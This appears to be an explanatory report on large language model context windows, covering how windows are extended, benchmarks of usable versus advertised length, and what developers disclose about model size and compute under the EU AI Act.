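Long prompts can be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer documentation for a model released in autumn 2026, says that the price of input doubles for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. At the doubled rate of $20 per million tokens, the longest input the model accepts costs about $18. Prices vary widely between developers. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, a software vendor's survey from June 2026, puts the cost of filling a million-token window at $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $10 for Claude Fable 5.

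### How developers lengthen the window

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a model needs a way to mark each token's position. Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. A model trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens has never processed the angles for later positions and tends to fail there.

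Developers can get around this by shrinking the angles so that a longer text fits into the familiar range. A popular version called YaRN mostly leaves the fast rotations alone, since they distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slows the others. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, used YaRN to extend Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. The method can be applied by changing a setting, so a window can quadruple without the model learning anything new about long texts.

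Training on long texts, as Meituan did with LongCat-2.0, is more thorough but also more expensive, because of the growing cost of attention.

Other designs change attention itself. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, such as the most recent few thousand. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. Both process long inputs with much less computation, but the model may miss details in the skipped tokens or details left out of the summary.

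*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reviews why models' usable context is shorter than their advertised context and identifies three main causes: the positions that appear in the training data, the limits of position encodings, and constraints on attention computation. Developers adjust these same factors to lengthen the context window, so they can raise the advertised limit without fixing the underlying weakness.

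### Growth to a million tokens

Developers publish context windows even for closed models because customers need to know how much input the service accepts, so the growth of these windows is well documented. Epoch AI collected the windows of 123 models and fitted a trend to those whose windows were among the ten longest at release. From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the longest windows grew about 30-fold per year, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. The table shows some of the models in this data that held the record for longest window.

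| Released | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-M | 8,000 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |

Most of the growth in advertised context length came in the first year. After Gemini 1.5 Pro, only Llama 4 Scout advertised a longer context, and its context was still the longest in Morph's comparison 14 months later.

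The leading developers settled on context windows of around 1 million tokens, whereas 30-fold annual growth would have turned a million-token window in mid-2025 into a 30-million-token window by mid-2026. *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for both of OpenAI's latest models. The more expensive one is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, for which TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch* gives the same price and window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists the same for its successor, Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) specifies up to 1 million. The open-weight models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 also have 1-million-token windows, and Morph counted thirteen models at or above that length in June.

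Advertised context length no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another, or even from much weaker ones. Models with million-token windows range from Llama 4 Maverick, with an ECI of 133, to Claude Fable 5, with 162.5. OpenAI's windows have also shrunk and grown again. GPT-4.1 had a 1-million-token window in April 2025, while the later and stronger GPT-5.2 had 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

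The same model can have different context limits depending on how people use it. Claude Fable 5 accepts 1 million tokens when programmers connect to it directly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The limit is 500,000 tokens in the company's paid chat service, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The parameters are presumably the same in both cases, so the difference is a decision about the service.

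Users can enter less text than the advertised context length suggests. OpenAI specifies that GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens consists of at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), a guide for social scientists, notes that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between models. Two windows of a million tokens may therefore hold different amounts of the same text.

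### Finding a sentence, and harder retrieval

The best-known long-input test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model about it. The question usually shares words with the needle, so attention can find the needle by matching those words, and a model can pass without understanding anything else in the text. Leading models already had near-perfect scores by mid-2025, which led many people to assume that they handled long inputs well in general, but the test doesn't show this.

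*Needle Threading* (2024) used harder retrieval tasks and inputs of up to nearly a million tokens. The researchers mapped accuracy by input length and needle position, rather than averaging all the results, to find each model's effective length, beyond which retrieval became unreliable. For a single needle, they used the worst position so that the effective length would hold wherever the needle was. They measured length in characters so that they could compare models with different tokenizers. Most of the models had an effective length far below their advertised limit.

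Nvidia's RULER benchmark, also from 2024, goes beyond retrieval with tasks such as tracing chains of variables that refer to one another and finding the most frequent words in a text. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it still beats a fixed baseline score. *AI-native Memory* (2024) cites RULER results showing that models with the same advertised length can have very different effective lengths. GPT-4 and ChatGLM, a Chinese model, both had windows of 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4's effective length was 64,000 tokens and ChatGLM's was 4,000.

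NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example that Chroma reproduces, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to connect the question to the needle by knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. tianpan.co's blog post *The Right-Edge Accuracy Drop* (2026) summarises the results for thirteen models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, eleven of them scored less than half of their short-input scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

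Chroma objects that NoLiMa tests two abilities at once, since 72.4% of its question-needle pairs require outside knowledge. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why they fall as the text gets longer. A model that has this knowledge when the text is short still has it when the text is long, so the extra text must make the connection between question and needle harder to find.

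### Recall among similar passages

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can distinguish one passage from similar ones. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about the same animal. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third poem, so it has to keep track of the poems' order as well as their subject.

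More needles make the test harder. With two needles there is one similar passage that the model could confuse with the right one, and with eight there are seven. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use the eight-needle version as their main long-input test, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

In June 2025 Epoch AI's best model on long inputs was a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on eight needles it scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting. By autumn 2026 the test was nearly solved. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives these scores for a revised version of the eight-needle test:

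| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The 2025 and 2026 results come from different test set-ups, and *Long Context Benchmarks* warns against comparing scores across them, partly because developers use different amounts of reasoning. But these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 8,000 tokens to nearly a million. Context windows of about a million tokens had existed since 2024, so almost all of this progress was in how well models used the text they could already accept.

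The table also shows that scores still fall as the input gets longer, though only slightly in the best model. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points when the input doubled, and GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4. A near-perfect score on MRCR shows that a model can locate and copy the right passage, but not that it can draw conclusions from a million tokens of evidence.

Fiction.LiveBench measures how well a model understands stories of up to 192,000 tokens. Answering a question can require connecting several events from different chapters, and the text may never state the answer directly. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, most models scored below 80% at the maximum length, though a few scored higher.

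### Separating length from difficulty

If a longer input also makes the task harder, a lower score could be due to the length, the difficulty or both. For example, finding a route through a network of 1,000 points is harder than finding one through 100. Chroma's researchers tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and the needle the same and adding only irrelevant text. They ran nearly 200,000 queries on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and versions of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, using eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

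Accuracy fell as the input grew in all the experiments, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some close to it in wording and meaning and others less so. On short inputs, the stronger models could find even the least similar needles, so those needles weren't too hard in themselves.

Adding one distractor, a sentence that almost answers the question, lowered accuracy. Adding four lowered it further, and the loss of accuracy grew with input length. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. A distractor might attribute the advice to a professor or quote the classmate's worst advice. Real documents often contain similar near-matches, such as earlier drafts of a contract or last year's sales figures.

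Models with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. When distractors were present, Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but only the first is easy for a user to notice.

The needle's position made no notable difference in these experiments. Older studies, however, found that models overlooked information in the middle of a text, so newer models may have largely overcome this problem for simple retrieval.

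Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because weak performance on long inputs is a reason to buy software that selects the relevant passages. But the company published its code, so others can repeat the tests. The greater limitation now is that all the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the MRCR scores suggest that the best current ones decline much less. The experiments still show that irrelevant text alone can lower accuracy, well before an input reaches the window's limit.

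### The maximum effective context window

*Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. It defines a model's maximum effective context window as the input length at which accuracy starts to decline measurably on a given type of problem. All the models tested fell far short of their advertised windows, some by as much as 99%. A few failed with as little as 100 tokens of input, and most had deteriorated severely by 1,000.

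Those figures are startling, because models routinely work with far longer documents. The design explains much of the discrepancy. Paulsen made up 10,000 people, each with a number of coloured objects, in sentences such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons." Eleven models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, received random selections of these sentences in random order and had to answer one of four types of question:

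1. How many objects does a particular person have?
2. How many objects of a particular colour or kind are there?
3. How many objects are there in total?
4. Who has objects of a particular colour, sorted by name, and what long number results from joining their counts together in that order?

Only the first question keeps the task the same as the input grows. In the third, each additional sentence adds another number to the sum. At roughly ten tokens per sentence, a 1,000-token input contains about a hundred numbers, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The fourth question requires searching, sorting and copying, and one mistake again makes the answer wrong. Results on these questions depend at least as much on how many steps of arithmetic or sorting a model can carry out without a mistake as on how much text it can use.

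The definition is also strict. With more than 66,000 results, even a slight decline is statistically detectable, so a model can exceed its maximum effective window and still answer most questions correctly.

Paulsen also found that the ranking of the models changed with the kind of question. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of the best at adding up selected items but one of the worst at looking up a single person. A ranking of models by usable length therefore holds only for the kind of task used to measure it.

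### The length at 80% accuracy

Epoch AI's estimates allow the most direct comparison of advertised and usable length, because they apply one rule to many models. They combine Fiction.LiveBench with the easy, two-needle version of MRCR:

1. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the length counts as an equal step.
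2. It reads off the length at which the line crosses 80%, and discards models for which this is less than 50 tokens.
3. It averages the lengths from the two benchmarks. If a model has results on only one, Epoch AI first estimates the missing length from the relation between the two benchmarks in other models.

The table gives a selection of the results. The last column divides the estimated length by the advertised window.

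| Model | Released | Advertised window | Estimated length at 80% accuracy | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 1 million | 474 | 0.05% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,530 | 1.3% |
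| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout had the longest context window of any model in the data, but its estimated usable length was about 460 tokens, less than a page of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advertised window was a tenth of Scout's, but its usable length was nearly 1,900 times as long. Anyone who chose between them by advertised window would have picked the wrong model for long documents.

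These two cases are extreme, but the wider data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI has estimates of usable context length for 26 models and variants released from April to June 2025. For the 11 with windows of a million tokens or more, the estimates range from 91 to 877,000 tokens, with a median of about 13,600. For the 15 with shorter windows, they range from 163 to 126,000, with a median of about 4,000. The higher median for long windows is due entirely to Google's Gemini models. The other five long-window models, from Meta and OpenAI, all had usable lengths below 2,500 tokens.

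Reasoning before answering affected usable context length more than the size of the context window did. Epoch AI lists several models a second time, apparently with 8,000 tokens set aside for reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's usable length rose from 2,611 to 13,533 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 18,442 to 141,892, while their context windows stayed the same. A model that can write down relevant passages as it finds them doesn't have to combine them all in a single pass.

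Five Qwen3 models also allow a small test of the earlier prediction that performance on questions about a supplied text depends mostly on active parameters. Alibaba released all five in April 2025, and they have the same context window of about 131,000 tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Estimated length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6,366 |
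| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 3,989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 689 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 681 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 163 |

The models rank almost exactly in order of active parameters. The largest model by total parameters comes second, and the one with the fewest active parameters comes last, although it has nearly as many total parameters as the top-ranked model. These five estimates are too few and too noisy to be conclusive, but they fit the theory better than the general benchmark scores did.

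### Why the extreme estimates are weak

The figure of 877,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the average of two lengths, one from Fiction.LiveBench and one from MRCR, and at least one of them must come from extending a line beyond the data. Fiction.LiveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. If the length from that benchmark were within the tested range, the MRCR length would have to be at least 1.56 million tokens to produce the average, which is more than the model accepts.

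Small errors in the slope of such a line lead to large errors in the result. Suppose a model scores 90% at 192,000 tokens. If its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points with each further doubling, it reaches 80% at 768,000 tokens. If it falls by 3 points, it reaches 80% at 1.9 million tokens. These two slopes are hard to tell apart from the test results, and the line may not stay straight. Epoch AI describes its estimates beyond the tested range as less reliable.

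The four versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the data suggest how large the errors can be. Their estimated lengths are 122,505 tokens in March 2025, 13,643 in April, 25,747 in May and 876,930 in June. The names of the March and April versions both contain the date 25 March, so they were probably the same or nearly the same model, yet their estimates differ by a factor of nine. One possible reason is that 26 of the 56 models with any results had only one of the two benchmarks, and the relation used to fill in the other is loose, with an R² of 0.37.

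A very low usable length reflects weak comprehension as well as the effect of length. Llama 4 Scout's usable length of 464 tokens, for example, means that it was already below 80% on fairly short inputs. A model that scored 75% at every length would have no usable length by this measure, even though longer inputs did not lower its score. NoLiMa avoids this problem by comparing each model with its own score on short inputs, but that method can overrate a model that does badly from the start.

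Despite these objections, the contrast between Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro holds, because a large gap would remain even if both estimates were off by a factor of ten. The trend over time is less certain. Epoch AI found that the length at which top models reach 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months. Its fitted annual growth rate is 3,000-fold, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Usable length was probably growing faster than context windows, but how much faster is unclear.

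The choice of test matters more than any of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's usable length was about 877,000 tokens on a test with two needles and stories, but only around 8,000 with eight needles.

### What a long window makes possible

A context window shows which tasks a model can attempt in one go. Epoch AI's conversion rates are 4/3 tokens per English word and 10 tokens per line of code. At those rates, a window of 128,000 tokens holds 96,000 words, about the length of a long novel, and a million tokens hold 750,000 words or 100,000 lines of code. Someone who wants a model to read three long novels together can rule out Kimi K2, which has a 128,000-token window, without testing it.

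The context window is also a strict limit, whereas usable length has no sharp cutoff because accuracy declines gradually as a text grows. When a text exceeds the window, some services reject the request. Others silently drop the earliest part, and *LLMs in Qualitative Research* warns that people who use a chat interface may not notice. A researcher who pastes in forty interviews could receive a summary of only the last thirty.

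The context window works best as a minimum requirement when comparing models. A buyer can exclude models whose windows are too short for the job, and should choose among the rest by their accuracy on similar tasks at a similar length.

### Working past the window

Even the minimum requirement has become less strict, because software can manage what goes into the model's context window. This matters most for agents, systems that let a model carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Each file an agent opens and each test it runs adds to the input, so a few hours of work can fill a million-token window.

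When the context window is nearly full, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the session so far and the software replaces the full record with it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that token count is often a concern well before then, because a model's reasoning can deteriorate at much shorter lengths. An agent may therefore do better by compacting early, and a longer window wouldn't remove the reason to do so.

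According to OpenAI, summarizing earlier context, known as compaction, can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed or how a component behaves, and repeated summaries lose more each time. With GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced an alternative in its coding tool, Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows for details the notes omit, such as a test result.

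Agents can do the same with documents by storing them outside the context window and loading only the passages they need. This also removes much of the irrelevant text that lowered accuracy in Chroma's experiments. Some tasks don't require the model to read the text at all. An agent that can run code could answer Paulsen's question about the total number of objects with a short program that would work as well for 10,000 people as for ten.

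With these methods, the amount of material a system can work through no longer depends directly on the model's window, and two products built on the same model may differ greatly in how well they handle long tasks. A long window that the model uses well is still valuable when the answer depends on the whole text at once. For example, an agent checking whether any two clauses in a 2,000-page contract conflict can't simply search for the conflict, because it doesn't know the wording in advance, and a summary may have left out one of the clauses.

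## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Context length is the only one of the three numbers that all the leading developers publish. Whether a model's size is public depends mostly on whether people can download the model. If they can, the developer gains little by hiding its size, because anyone can count the parameters. Developers of closed models can keep the size secret, and the companies with the strongest closed models mostly do.

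### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists the sizes of all eight models OpenAI trained for it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It also gives each model's number of layers, width and number of attention heads. OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens.

Readers can check GPT-3's published count of 175 billion parameters against its disclosed architecture. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, a third of them in attention and the rest in the feed-forward network. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion parameters, within 1% of the published count. Because the model is dense, its training compute can be calculated from its total parameter count and its 300 billion training tokens as 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

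In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to share further technical details with outside experts, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published an unconfirmed report that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. According to the report, the model had 16 experts of roughly 111 billion parameters each, and it processed each token with two of them plus 55 billion parameters that it used for every token.

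The reported figures for GPT-4 are consistent with one another. Sixteen experts and the shared part add up to 1.83 trillion parameters, of which about 277 billion would be active. Training would have taken 6 × (277 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the compute SemiAnalysis reported. But carefully guessed figures would be consistent too, and OpenAI has never confirmed any of them. If the account is right, total parameters grew tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while active parameters grew by about 60%.

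### Who publishes what

The table shows what eight developers have made public about the model named in each entry. Most of the "no" entries come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed what companies disclosed about their mid-2025 flagship models.

| Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window (tokens) | Training compute |
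|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No (o3) | No (o3) | 1,050,000 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No (o3) |
| Anthropic | No (Claude 4) | No (Claude 4) | 1 million (Claude Fable 5.2) | No (Claude 4) |
| Google | No (Gemini 2.5) | No (Gemini 2.5) | 1 million (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | No (Gemini 2.5) |
| SpaceXAI | 1.5 trillion, according to Elon Musk (Grok 4.5) | No (Grok 4.5) | 256,000 (Grok 4) | No (Grok 3) |
| Meta | 400 billion (Llama 4 Maverick) | 17 billion (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1 million (Llama 4 Maverick) | No (Llama 4) |
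| DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro) | 49 billion (V4-Pro) | 1 million (V4-Pro) | No (R1); outside estimate for V4-Pro |
| Moonshot | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 32 billion (Kimi K2.5) | 1 million (Kimi K3) | Outside estimate (Kimi K2.5) |
| Alibaba | 2.4 trillion (Qwen 3.8) | 95 billion (Qwen 3.8) | 256,000 (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B) | No (Qwen 3) |

Disclosure depends more on the product than on the company. OpenAI published the total and active parameter counts of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, but withheld those of o3 in the same year.

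Most of the undisclosed sizes are those of the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 ranking in which the top four models are closed and the next four are open. Anyone studying how size relates to capability at the very top therefore has no official size figures.

Training compute is rarely public even for open models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 open releases from 17 model families against 24 of the Index's indicators, all concerning the main stage of training. Only two releases stated the compute of the final training run to the required standard. The standard is strict, and a report could fail if it gave chip-hours without explaining how it arrived at them. But 37 of the 41 disclosed how much data they used, so outsiders can usually estimate the compute.

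Later releases often came with less documentation. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, Islam and Zaman found that the documentation score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3, and Llama's fell from 10 to 6 before rising to 8. A score could fall without the company withdrawing anything, because earlier documents counted only if the developer explicitly stated that they still applied. Some of the declines may therefore reflect only a failure to repeat what had not changed. This kind of decline doesn't affect parameter counts as long as the model files remain available.

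### Musk's figures for Grok

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is a partial exception among the closed developers. Its owner, Elon Musk, often mentions the total parameter counts of its Grok models in posts and speeches.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Planned |
| April 2026 | Two unnamed models | 6 trillion and 10 trillion | In training |
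| May or June 2026 | V9-Medium, the basis of Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Training complete |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | In training |

The Grok 5 figures come from *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) and the Grok 4.6 figure from *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (2026), both published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* quotes Musk's post on Grok 4.5 and dates his first announcement of the finished V9 model to late May, but Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives 5 June.

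These are statements of intent as much as disclosures. Musk didn't say which of the two largest models would become Grok 5. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not come out by early December. According to 凤凰网, the company had not by then officially published the model's final total parameters, active parameters or training compute.

Musk's totals also don't rise steadily from one version to the next. He described 6 trillion parameters as double the size of the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, so that model would have 3 trillion and Grok 4.5 would be half as large. In June 2026 the model serving Grok's users on X, v8-small, had only 0.5 trillion. Yet Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus in early tests, and perhaps surpassed it.

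None of these statements includes an active count. When xAI released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, for download in 2024, it said that a quarter of the parameters were active for each token. Grok 4.5's active count has to be guessed. The mixture-of-experts models compared earlier have between 11 and 33 total parameters for each active one. At those ratios, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters would use roughly 45 to 140 billion per token.

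This threefold range also applies to training compute. If Grok 4.5 had trained on 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat-2.0 did, its compute would be between 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of training tokens is also unknown, so the real range is wider.

Musk expected Grok 4.6 to run almost as fast as the 1.5-trillion-parameter model, which suggests that the active parameter count grew by less than the total did. Faster software could have the same effect, and SpaceXAI spent six to eight months of 2026 rewriting the programs that train and run its models.

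For some newer designs, even the active parameter count would not be enough to estimate compute per token. In early December 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly. Each parameter in a repeated layer is used several times per token, so the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter underestimates the compute. 凤凰网 reports a claim that GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

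### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled the Index three times since 2023. For the 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from training data to policies on how customers may use the model. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information.

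Four of the indicators cover the model itself: its basic properties (including size), a detailed description of its architecture, the models it derives from, and the computation and time it needs for a stated task. Nine more cover compute, including energy and water use.

| Company | Model | Overall (of 100) | Model information (of 4) | Compute (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 4 | 9 |
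| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 1 |

The overall score is a poor guide to whether a company discloses a model's size. Anthropic scored well above DeepSeek and Alibaba, although both publish parameter counts and Anthropic doesn't. Its lead comes from other topics, such as usage policies and reducing risks. Its only point for model information was for naming the models that Claude 4 derives from. We can infer this from the published totals, because only seven companies scored anything for model information and all seven received that point.

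Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. DeepSeek's four compute points were for disclosing the training time, the hardware, who owns it and how the company divides compute between teams. Wan, Klyman and colleagues note that the companies are most secretive about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop came from changes to the test. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine stayed the same and several became stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked also fell, from 74% to 30%.

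### Reasons for withholding sizes

Competition is the explanation for secrecy that best fits developers' behaviour. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that companies that have invested heavily in compute see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold information about it. A rival that knew a leading model's total and active parameter counts would learn which design had worked at that scale without paying for the failed attempts. It would still lack the data and training methods, which can matter more, as DeepSeek's gains with its V3 design showed.

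A related motive for withholding the active parameter count is cost, because a customer who knew the count could estimate what the developer pays to run the model and bargain over the price. Developers are just as reluctant to publish the cost of training. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed it, reporting about $10 million and $7 to 8 million respectively.

IBM and Writer show that a company can sell access to its models and still disclose information about them. Writer's Palmyra X5 is closed, yet Writer received the point for model size. But IBM's figure is for a model with 8 billion parameters, and a company with a small, cheap model gives away much less by describing it than OpenAI or Google would.

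The safety argument for secrecy is harder to apply to a parameter count. Details of training methods could help someone build a dangerous model, but a single number would help very little. Perhaps the best safety reason to withhold it is that disclosure might encourage rivals to build something bigger. Developers also don't always treat secrecy as necessary for security. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason to withhold other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to receive the Index's point for it.

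Of the companies that declined to take part in the Index, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, one said it was too busy, and one said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. The last explanation is odd, because the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers take on some of the risk of the models they build into their products, so they have a reason to ask questions.

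### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep a record of the number of parameters for the authorities, but does not require them to publish it. *Annex XI*, which lists the technical documentation they must keep, also includes the computational resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* separately lists what a provider must tell downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. This list again includes the number of parameters and adds the maximum size of inputs and outputs, for example the context window, but it omits training compute.

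The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these lists into a *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies how precise each answer must be and who may see it. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
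| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Active parameters | Not on the form | Not on the form | Not on the form |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Compute for a stated task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

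The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request and can ask only for what it strictly needs. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of it.

The ranges give little information about the size of the largest models. The top range is "more than 1 trillion" parameters, so Kimi K3 would fall in the same range as a model half its size. A downstream provider comparing two leading models by total parameters will probably find the same box ticked for both.

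The lack of a row for active parameters matters least to the AI Office, which can estimate the average active count from two other answers. If a provider reports 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 3.5 × 10¹³ training tokens, the active count is 1.0 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 48 billion. The estimate would be less exact if the compute figure included a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text as well as learning from it. National authorities can't make the same estimate accurately because they get only the order of magnitude of the compute, which leaves it uncertain by a factor of ten.

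Wan, Klyman and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer as full signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in late 2025. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. The obligations began in August 2025, and penalties for breaching them apply from August 2026. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

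### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 30 times the training compute of GPT-3 and half of what SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, as the accounting firm EY (2025) explains.

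The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria for such a designation, which begin with the number of parameters, then the quality or size of the training data, and then the training compute. The Act doesn't specify how many parameters are enough, or whether to count total or active parameters.

The Act is more specific about what makes a model general-purpose. European Commission guidance quotes a recital, an explanatory passage in the law, under which a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained broadly on a large amount of data. This parameter threshold is very low today, and even the second-smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model from 2024 exceeds it.

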